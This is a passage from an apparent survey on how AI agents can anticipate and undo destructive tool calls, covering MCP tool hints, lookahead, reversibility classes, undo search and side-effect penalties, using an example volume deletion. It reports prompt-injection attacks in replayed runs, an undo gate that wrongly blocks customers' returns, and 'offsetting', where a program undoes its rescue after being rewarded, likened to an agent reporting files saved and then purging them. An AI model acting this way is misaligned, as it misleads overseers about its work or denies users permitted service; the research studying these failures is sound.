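These figures concern choosing the next tool, not avoiding damage. A contract in this scheme lists what a call produces but has no separate field for what it destroys. The models also inferred the risk labels much less accurately than the rest, getting about two thirds of them right on average from names, descriptions, schemas or documentation. The traces came mainly from successful runs with simulated results, so they could miss a tool's most dangerous behaviour, which may well be rare.

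The most direct way to learn a tool's effects is to run it and compare the data before and after, if there is a safe copy to run it on. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, did this for the 128 functions in a widely used test of tool calling, and found 79 that only read and 49 that write. Deciding which of the writes were destructive took judgement, so they asked two people and two language models. The four agreed on 38 of the 49. They disagreed, for example, on whether overwriting a file counts as deletion, which both models said it did and both people said it did not. To be cautious, the researchers treated a function as destructive if any of the four had called it that.

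### The four hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's application, called the client, passes on the agent's calls. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach tool annotations to each tool. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour, and Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their meanings and the values that a client should assume when the server leaves them out:

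| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they be destructive rather than only additions? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

The defaults assume the worst, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might destroy something.

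Idempotence matters most when a call times out and the agent can't tell whether it worked. Repeating a payment may pay an invoice twice. Repeating `delete_volume("vol-7")` is normally harmless, because the volume is already gone. But if the agent has since created a replacement with the same name and loaded the test data, a late retry deletes the replacement. The idempotence hint doesn't cover this case, because it describes only the effect of repeating a call, not what happened between the attempts.

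Anyone can write a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server and label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol's official programming documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, therefore warns clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during its design what a client could do with a label it could not trust. Trust matters most for `readOnlyHint`, because clients mainly use it to skip a confirmation, and a false label could let a harmful action run without one. A false "destructive" label does less damage because it only leads to an unnecessary question.

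Even accurate tool annotations can provide very little information. Many coding agents do most of their work through a single tool that runs shell commands, and that tool has the same annotations whether the command lists a folder or erases it. Similarly, `delete_volume` has one set of hints for every volume in the account. The hints also don't include a rating of how easily someone could reverse a change.

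Trofimov and Novikov collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. At least one of the four annotation fields was filled in on 74% of the tools, but this share falls to 52.8% without a single publisher that supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field on all of them. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful `destructiveHint`, since the field does not apply to read-only tools, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. In a smaller random sample, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server in that sample had annotations on either all its tools or none, so an agent that finds one unlabelled tool should expect the rest of the server's tools to be unlabelled too.

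It is also unclear whether models use the hints when they have them. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych tested eight models with and without accurate read-only, destructive and idempotent hints in the function descriptions. No model's accuracy changed significantly. Unnecessary destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Seven of the eight were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none had instructions to use the hints, so a larger model with clear instructions might do better. For now, it is safer to use the hints in the client, where ordinary software can require confirmation regardless of how the model responds to them.

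### Imagining the outcome first

In lookahead, an agent predicts the results of several possible actions before choosing one. Many recent systems have the language model write these predictions itself. This seems well suited to avoiding accidents, because a model that predicts a command will empty a production database might then choose a different action.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested what the predictions contribute. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves objects. At each of 1,590 decisions the agent had four possible actions, one of which could not work in the current situation. For each action *a* the model wrote a note *n* predicting what would happen. The same model then rated the action from 1 to 9 given the history *h* and the note, and the agent took the action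 with the highest expected rating:

score(*a*) = Σ *r* · P(*r* | *h*, *a*, *n*), summed over ratings *r* from 1 to 9

A planning program with full knowledge of the house worked out which action was best. The researchers then replaced the notes and changed nothing else. Some of the new notes were placebos, such as bland text of the same length or a prediction for a different action. Others gave the true result, found by carrying out the action in the simulation. The first row below shows the share of best actions chosen, and the other rows show changes from that share in percentage points.

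| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Bland text of equal length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| A prediction for another action | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

Wrong notes hurt and true ones helped, so the models were clearly using them. But the models' own predictions made no more difference than the bland text did. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was already at a bin with a CD on it, but it predicted that "going to" the bin would reveal the CD, so it preferred that move, which did nothing, to picking the CD up. The two larger models wrongly predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions, but their ratings already reflected most of the failures they recognised.

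The predictions did help over whole games. Qwen-27B solved 81.3% of 134 games without notes and 90.3% with its own predictions, about as many as with true results (88.8%). Accuracy does not explain the gain, because when the agent acted on a prediction of where to find the object it wanted, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions work mainly by reminding the agent of facts from a long history when it chooses an action.

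They warn that an agent which trusts its own optimistic simulations may take an action whose preconditions don't hold and cause side effects in real systems. They suggest checking with the environment or a stronger model before acting. Some evidence supports using a stronger model. Qwen-27B's predictions raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points, while Llama-8B's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

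The experiment is a limited guide to accidents because nothing in ALFWorld is valuable, the models are far from the strongest available, and Qwen-27B ran with its reasoning mode off. A better model would predict the general behaviour of `delete_volume` more accurately, but it couldn't infer from general knowledge which server is using vol-7 today. An agent that assumes vol-7 belongs to staging will predict a successful reset of staging, and that prediction is no evidence that the assumption is right. Lookahead is more useful if the agent saw the volume's name in a production settings file an hour earlier, because thinking through the deletion can remind the agent of what it saw.

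### Reads that have consequences

So far the remedy for uncertainty has been to look something up, which usually changes nothing but sometimes does. Opening a message may send its author a read receipt. Some links to passwords work only once, and a program that reads a job from a queue may also remove it, so no other program sees it.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice when reading something limits what they can do later. The test used 60 short stories in which the agent can travel back in time once to change something. Under one version of the rules, reading a record doesn't limit what the agent can change. Under the other, whatever the agent has read in a record stays true, so the agent can no longer change it.

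In one story, a dance goes ahead only if somebody loaded a dragon's head onto a van and the agent sends the dancers to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that somebody loaded the head. The agent can go back and load it, and a notice gives the right gate, so an agent that reads only the notice succeeds every time. There is a 70% chance that a photograph of the hall, taken after the van left, shows the head still on its stand. Under the second rule, an agent that sees this can no longer load the head. Looking at the photograph first therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

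In the 30 stories with a trap of this kind, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule, because after reading the record they almost always gave up the change or acknowledged that it would fail. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. With a reminder under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rate fell to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, but GPT-4o-mini did not improve. Stating the reminder once in the rules instead prevented only a third to a half of these reads.

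Zhang tested a time-travel task rather than real tools, so the result may not carry over to work such as server administration. Still, the reminder's success contrasts with the failure of the MCP hints in *CAREFUL-BENCH*. Zhang's notes were sentences describing a consequence for the agent's own task, shown when the agent was making its choice, while the MCP hints were true-or-false labels in a function's documentation. It would be worth testing whether "this call may delete data that other services use" works better than `destructiveHint: true`.

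### Predicting the deletion of vol-7

The agent resetting the shop's staging database can now describe what `delete_volume("vol-7")` would do and what it needs to find out to be more specific.

| Predicted effect | Fact to look up |
|---|---|
| The provider removes everything stored on vol-7 | Which databases are on it, and when a program last wrote to them |
| Any server using vol-7 loses the disk, and the database on it stops | Which servers have vol-7 attached, and whether they belong to staging or production |
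| Programs that use the database start to fail | Which services have that database's address in their settings |
| The provider may remove the volume's snapshots too | What the provider's documentation states about deletion through the API |
| Scheduled jobs that expect vol-7 fail | Which scripts and configuration files mention vol-7 |
| Shoppers may see errors and buy elsewhere | Whether customers reach any of the affected services |

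The agent can find most of these facts with one or two harmless queries, and the list of attached servers is the most informative. If vol-7 is attached to a production server, deleting it isn't part of resetting staging, and the agent can stop predicting. If staging and production both use it, deleting it would probably have effects similar to those of the PocketOS accident.

A volume with no server attached may still be needed. It could be left over from an old test, or it could be a production disk that somebody detached ten minutes ago to move to a larger machine. The time of the last write would help distinguish the two cases.

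The agent should also confirm which account and region its credential connects to, since another volume called vol-7 could exist elsewhere. It should then repeat the attachment query just before deleting the volume, in case a colleague has attached it in the meantime. Some providers refuse to delete a volume that a server is using, which would prevent the worst mistake, but the agent should check the documentation to find out whether its provider does this, rather than attempting a deletion.

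## Judge whether the change can be undone

Once the agent knows what `delete_volume("vol-7")` would change, it needs to find out whether anyone could undo the deletion. That depends on what any backup leaves out, who can restore the volume, and whether restoring it would conflict with other people's work.

### Exact restoration

Restoration brings back the earlier state itself. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it: a full record of that state, permission to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. An agent may have an audit log of every old value in a customer table but no permission to write to the table, or it may have permission but no saved values. And once a competitor has read a confidential price list, restoring the list from a complete backup doesn't undo the disclosure.

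Whether a change can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it, because they may need permission. Railway's staff could reverse the PocketOS deletion but the customer could not, so an agent should judge reversibility by what it and its user can undo.

A record can also look complete when it isn't. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool made a Git commit (a saved version of the code) halfway through a merge, which combines two lines of work. The documented undo command restored the files and the branch but lost Git's notes that a merge was in progress.

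Whether a change can be undone also depends on timing. Many databases can cancel a group of changes with the command `ROLLBACK`, but only until the program commits them. A database tool in the same tests committed each change before returning its result, so by the time an agent saw the result, `ROLLBACK` could no longer cancel the change.

### Compensation

Many actions can't be exactly reversed, so an agent can only compensate for them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the examples of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee and sending a correction after a mistaken email. The idea comes from databases. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long job split into steps, each with its own compensating step. If a travel booking fails at the third step, the program compensates for the second and then the first.

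Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful because it means that even a more capable model can't remove a cancellation fee after the booking. Tool developers can instead add a free cancellation period, and the agent can leave the booking until last.

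An agent can avoid undoing more than it has to. Zhai and colleagues tested agents with simulated users who changed their minds partway through a task. One method went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new request, and another undid everything and started again. A language model rated the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale, but the first method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for the second.

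Compensation is itself an action, so it can go wrong. If a refund request times out, for example, retrying it risks paying twice, as with any other payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique code to every write let the service recognise repeats and cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

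Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is compensable. Zhai and colleagues say it is, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. A second message can repair the damage from a wrong meeting time, but it can't make the recipient forget a colleague's salary. The answer depends on what the email contains, so no single label for `send_email` will be right every time.

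### Undoing local and remote changes together

An agent's work often changes files on one computer and records on another. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores only the local files, the report reverts but the database stays as the agent left it. The two no longer match, and this combination of versions never existed before.

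The system takes snapshots of local files and running programs, saving only what has changed since the last snapshot. Remote services may not offer snapshots, so the system records a compensating action for each supported call. Before a database update, for example, it saves the original values of the affected rows. To undo changes, it restores the local snapshot and runs the compensating actions. The system added 1% to 3% to the time that system and database administration tasks took.

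The agent also needs to know that a rollback has happened. Its conversation history still lists calls whose effects were undone, and it could mistake them for finished work. Guo and colleagues therefore add a description of the restored state to the conversation and keep a note of what failed, so that the agent doesn't try it again. Rollback still can't reverse changes to a remote service that has no suitable undo operation.

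### Five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into a scale that a program can apply before each call:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Running a query that only reads |
| R1, restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent can write back and no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Committing code to Git |
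| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without approval | Sending content to an outsider |

If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. A call that the program doesn't recognise counts as R4. Rules can lower the class for particular arguments, so that a general database tool gets a lower class for a simple read than for a deletion. Such rules need care, because a query that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads but can call a function that writes.

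Unless the action is a disclosure, a company can also lower it to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The program must confirm that the save succeeded before it makes the call. Otherwise, the original class applies.

The scale leaves out severity, so an agent that followed the suggested policy exactly would ask before deleting a worthless log that has no copy.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 are in R0 and 115 are in R4, leaving only 88 in the three classes between them. The researchers drafted the labels with AI help and still call them drafts.

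Of the 481 labels compared with classes derived from the tools' own annotations, 118 differed. The annotations gave a more cautious class for 85 of these and a less cautious one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the four MCP hints cannot express that an action is compensable. For 20 tools, a program relying on the hints would have gone ahead where the registry required approval.

A human review gives more reason for doubt. One of the researchers, Sufi, rated 148 of the tools and matched the registry on 75. He rated 67 as less reversible than the registry did and six as more reversible. He mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches, so the result measures neither accuracy nor agreement between independent people. Even so, only one of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable (R1) kept that class. Unreliable labels matter most in R1 because an agent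 can make changes in that class without asking.

People disagree partly because a tool's name doesn't show whether its effect can be undone. For example, the researchers typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the browser tab, and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored the draft, but Safari didn't. A draft in a rich text editor was lost in all three browsers. If the page saved every keystroke to the computer, the final text survived in all three. An agent would have to know the browser and the page to classify `close_tab` correctly.

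### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see what the classes would do in practice. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

A rule requiring approval for every write would have stopped 18 of the 29 actions. The reversibility system would have stopped all 29 with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs (1,904, compared with 1,895 for the rule), which looks like a large gain.

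However, the whole gain depended on how the researchers classified web visits. Fetching a page can leak information, because the requested address can contain private text that reaches whoever runs the site. The system therefore treated a web visit as irreversible if the agent had already read data in that session and nobody had approved the destination. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the total fell back to 18. All 11 extra cases came from one simulated workplace, a chat service.

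The assumption is reasonable, since web requests can leak data. But the replay supports monitoring what an agent reveals while it reads, and provides little evidence on whether five classes work better than two. It also can't show what would have happened next, because nobody reran the agents with the approval requests in place.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi used text files to test whether an undo can avoid wiping out later edits. An agent edited a file, in some cases a second writer then changed it too, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file:

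| Later change | Put the whole old file back | Put it back only if nothing else changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| Another paragraph | Later work erased | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| The same line | Later work erased | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

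A merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. When the agent and another writer have changed the same line, only a person can decide what it should contain.

The Git test failed in a more confusing way. A common undo command removes the latest commit, whoever made it. A colleague had committed after the agent, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was recoverable because their file was still on disk.

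In the database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have passed, because the two matched exactly. A proper check has to confirm that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

One remedy is to make the undo conditional. Suppose an agent has wrongly changed order 12 from "paid" to "refunded". It can reverse the change like this:

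```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid'
WHERE id = 12 AND status = 'refunded';
```

If a colleague has since changed the status to "disputed", the command matches no rows and leaves the colleague's entry alone. In the researchers' tests, conditional updates like this one restored the old value when nobody had touched the row, kept later edits to other rows, and did nothing when the row itself had changed. The tests always ran one writer at a time, so they don't show what happens when two people write at once.

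### Searching for an inverse action

Labels record a judgement someone made in advance. Another approach is to look for a way to undo each change when the agent proposes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that blocks a call unless the gate can find a sequence of other calls that would undo it.

A person first writes down how the tools relate to one another. Each relation has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how confident the person is in it, and a score:

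| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for this one | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The tool affects the outside world | 0 |

The loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. Before each change, the gate works in four steps:

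1. It goes back through the proposed calls, latest first, and looks up the relations that could undo each one.
2. It discards relations that nobody has confirmed and conditions that don't hold in the current data.
3. It combines the rest into possible undo plans and gives each plan the score of its weakest step.
4. It blocks the change unless at least one plan scores 0.80 or more.

Suppose changing a flight has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the gate allows the change. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and the gate would block it. A plan gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible call blocks the whole plan, which is sensible. But a plan with ten steps that each have a 10% loss scores the same as a plan with one. The gate adds up the losses separately, but only to choose between plans that have already passed.

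The gate never runs or simulates the undo plan, so the plan is a guess about recovery, though a person can inspect it. If the written relations are wrong, the plan will be wrong too.

Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and telecoms company, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. At the airline, the four weaker models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger models' scores fell by 0.07 and 0.12. At the shop, the score for gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

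The shop results make sense because the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for. A return is hard to reverse, but that doesn't justify refusing a customer who wants one.

The airline gains may not come from the search. The researchers also tested a version with one model, Qwen3-8B, that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. Blocking changes may have helped because a weak model's changes were so often mistakes. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so the search could still have safety benefits that they don't reflect.

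### How much recovery could cost

A change may be reversible in principle but take a ruinous amount of money or effort to reverse. Planning theory, the branch of AI that studies how to reach a goal through a series of actions, can describe this. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) covers actions that can have more than one outcome.

An action is weakly reversible if, after every possible outcome, some route back might succeed. It is strongly reversible if the agent can follow a recovery policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that is sure to bring it back eventually. This guarantee assumes that if the agent keeps repeating an action, each possible outcome of that action will occur sooner or later.

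Each kind has a cost, calculated for a given recovery policy:

weak cost = max over outcomes of (cheapest successful route back)

strong cost = max over outcomes of (most expensive route the policy could take)

An action is reversible within a budget *k* if some policy can undo it at a cost of at most *k*. Under the weak version, recovery within that budget is possible, while under the strong version it is guaranteed.

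Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping agent. Every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the item sells out, and the agent then has to search again. Adding is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, because the agent can get back to its earlier state with one action, whether or not the item reached the cart.

If the agent has instead placed an order, it can get back to a full cart before the item ships by cancelling, searching and adding the item again, for a cost of 3. After the item ships, the agent has to return it, search and add it again, for a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The weak cost is therefore 12. But adding the item might fail repeatedly, so the strong cost has no upper limit, even though the agent should succeed in the end.

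They suggest that an agent should consider asking a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget, even if its weak cost is low.

The researchers classified 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a possible way to undo 900 of them. Recovery was guaranteed for 383 of these at a limited worst-case cost, and for another 506 at an unlimited worst-case cost. A further 158 actions were irreversible, and the tests could not settle the remaining 813. These proportions shouldn't be applied to real tools, since 504 of the 506 actions with unlimited worst-case costs came from a single planning problem. The method also needs a complete list of what each action can do, which few companies have for their own systems.

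### Learning which changes are reversible

An agent could instead learn from experience which actions it can undo. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the program also estimates the chance, Φ, that it will return to a given state within *K* steps of taking a given action there.

After each action, the program notes the state it has just left and sets a deadline of *K* steps. If it gets back in time, it records *y* = 1, and otherwise *y* = 0. It then updates the estimate:

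Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + α*y*

Here α controls how quickly the estimate changes. The program also subtracts a penalty from its reward *r* for actions that seem hard to reverse:

*r*′ = *r* − λ(1 − Φ)

One test was CliffWalking, a game on a small grid. The player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff, which also sends them back to the start. The test used *K* = 2, α = 0.01, λ = 0.6 and a starting estimate of 0.1. Suppose the program steps to the right and gets back to its old square in time. The new estimate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109, and the adjusted reward for that step is −1 − 0.6 × 0.891, or about −1.53. After 100 such returns in a row, the estimate reaches about 0.67 and the adjusted reward about −1.20, as the program gradually stops penalising a harmless move.

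The full method cut falls from 2.2 per game to about 0.004. All of the improvement came from its rollback, which put the program back where it had been after a bad move and did just as well without the estimate. With the estimate alone, the program fell 2.38 times per game, slightly more often than with no protection. In a second game, about driving a taxi, the estimate alone was again slightly worse than no protection.

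Sorstkins and colleagues blame moves that leave the player in place or reset it. In CliffWalking, for example, a player who steps off the cliff from the starting square lands back on that square, so the estimate can come to treat the fall as reversible, even though returning there doesn't restore the 100 lost points.

An earlier measure by Grinsztajn and colleagues used the order of events. A change from one state to another is probably irreversible if recordings nearly always show the two states in that order, and probably reversible if both orders are equally common. Both measures depend on what the program happens to do, so if it never closes a door after opening it, opening the door will look irreversible even if the door can be closed.

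For an agent that manages servers, the larger problem is getting the experience. Deleting and restoring thousands of disposable volumes in a test account could teach it how such deletions usually turn out, but not where the backups of vol-7 are. The rollback that worked so well in the games also needs a way to restore the previous state, which the agent doesn't have after a bad deletion.

### Classifying the deletion of vol-7

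Suppose the agent has found that vol-7 holds both the shop's production database and its only backups. Deleting the volume would destroy the orders and every copy of them, so the call is R4. A program that checks only whether backups exist would get this wrong, because they exist until the call is made. The agent has to check which copies would survive the deletion. The same applies if the provider stores snapshots elsewhere but deletes them with the volume.

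If the shop copied the database every midnight to storage in a separate account, most of the data would survive, but the call still wouldn't be R1. The shop would stop taking orders until someone built a new volume and loaded the copy, and customers would see the failure. Waghmare and Sufi put losses of availability in R3, along with anything that needs a person to recover it.

Even R3 depends on how recent the copy is. At four in the afternoon, the midnight copy lacks 16 hours of orders. If staff can rebuild those from payment records and emails, as Crane did for his customers, R3 is still reasonable. If they can't, those orders are permanently lost, and the whole call is R4.

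An untested backup also gives weak reversibility at best, since nobody knows whether the restore will work. If the company has rehearsed the restore and knows it takes 40 minutes, it has some basis for a strong budget, although a rehearsal can't rule out every failure.

If vol-7 belongs to staging, the agent may be able to make the deletion R1 by saving a copy outside the volume, confirming that it can restore the copy, and making sure that no tester is still writing to the database. If a script can rebuild acceptable test data in a few minutes, R2 is enough and the agent may not need the copy.

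The agent could also postpone the deletion. It could detach vol-7 from the staging server, attach an empty volume in its place, and keep the old one for a week. The testers get their clean database in the morning, the shop pays for a week of extra storage, and anyone who needs the old data can ask for it back.

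## Measure how much an action disturbs and harms

Whether a deletion is permanent doesn't determine how bad it is, since a debugging log and a customer table can both be impossible to recover. Researchers have tried to write formulas that score consequences without listing every bad outcome. Impact measures score how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing. Counterfactual harm measures how much worse off an action leaves a person than they would otherwise have been. Most experiments with impact measures use small reinforcement learning programs rather than language models.

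### The side-effects problem

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then have to consider everything else in the room. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed looking for a general solution, since knocking over furniture is bad in most tasks. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the environment may reflect what people want. One of their suggestions was to penalize the agent for changing the environment, or to limit how much it may change.

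Many later measures follow the same pattern. At each step the agent receives

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here the deviation measure *d* is how far the current state is from the baseline, and β controls how much the penalty counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of how to balance the penalty against the reward. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. Walking around a vase takes only a little more time, so the penalty for breaking the vase should outweigh the reward for saving that time.

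### Relative reachability

One obvious way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But a penalty based on this measure reaches its maximum after a single irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent has lost access to. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

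R(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of γ^*N* that any policy can achieve

where *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ below 1, states that take longer to reach score lower. With γ = 1, the undiscounted version, R is the best available chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss across the set *S* of all possible states:

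d = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

Taking the maximum with zero means that better access to one state doesn't cancel the loss of another.

The test used a gridworld, a small board on which a program moves one square at a time, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the program can still move it. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting position, so the simpler measure gave both the maximum penalty and the program took the short one. With relative reachability, the program took the longer route, because pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable.

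The exact formula requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. A one-gigabyte disk alone has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states.

The formula also has a problem with data that it doesn't have with vases, because it uses the best possible policy, whether or not any agent could find it. The undiscounted formula would treat deleting rows from a database as reversible, since an agent with write access could in principle retype every row, even though nobody knows what the rows contained.

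### The same score for a log and a customer table

Suppose a disk holds a debugging log and a customer table, and the agent can only delete them. The disk has four possible states: both files, the log only, the table only, and neither. The agent can reach all four at first, counting the one it is in. After deleting either file it can reach only two. With no discount, each lost state contributes 1 and each remaining state contributes 0, so the penalty is

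(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

for the log and for the table alike. The formula has measured disturbance, not severity.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. Suppose the two states that include the customer table get a weight of 100 each and the other two get 1 each, for a total of 202.

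| File deleted | States lost | Unweighted penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Both files; log only | 0.5 | 101/202 = 0.5 |
| Customer table | Both files; table only | 0.5 | 200/202 = 0.99 |

The weights rank the table above the log, but the penalty for deleting the log is unchanged. This is because deleting the log makes the valuable state "both files" unreachable, and the formula doesn't account for "table only" being almost as good.

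Comparing the value of the best state still reachable works better. If the table is worth 100 and the log 1, that value is 101 at first, 100 after deleting the log, and 1 after deleting the table, so the losses are 1 and 100. But someone has to supply the values of the table and the log, because deleting either one affects reachability equally.

### Three baselines and what they reward

The choice of baseline can create incentives of its own, some of them perverse.

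| Baseline | The agent compares the current state with | Behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when the task began | Stopping other people's changes |
| Inaction | How things would be now if it had never acted | Undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped only its latest action | Leaving delayed damage to happen |

Krakovna and colleagues used a sushi restaurant to illustrate the first problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the program walks to its goal. The program took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state and the measure was relative reachability, because many states become unreachable once the customer has eaten the sushi. Similarly, a software agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting old files.

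With the inaction baseline, the program left the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline caused a problem in a second game, where a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt and the program earned a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline and the program was penalized for it at every step. The program took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, a behavior called offsetting. An agent asked to save some files from a scheduled purge might similarly restore them, report success, and then return them to the purge folder.

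The penalty caused this failure. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, a program with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase game, and one with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0. The undiscounted version avoided offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty to offset.

The stepwise baseline penalises each change once, when it happens, which removes the reason for offsetting. But on its own it misses delayed effects. If the program puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the state after the action and the baseline state, then compare the two futures.

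Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a case that this remedy also misses. An agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises opening the door, which the agent can't avoid. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommend going back to comparing the agent's actions with inaction from the start of the task. However, none of their test worlds rewards a rescue, so we can't tell from their results whether offsetting would return.

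Doing nothing may also be dangerous. In the 2018 paper's example, an agent is driving along a winding road and would crash if it did nothing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same problem can arise when an agent is halfway through moving a database to a new disk. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

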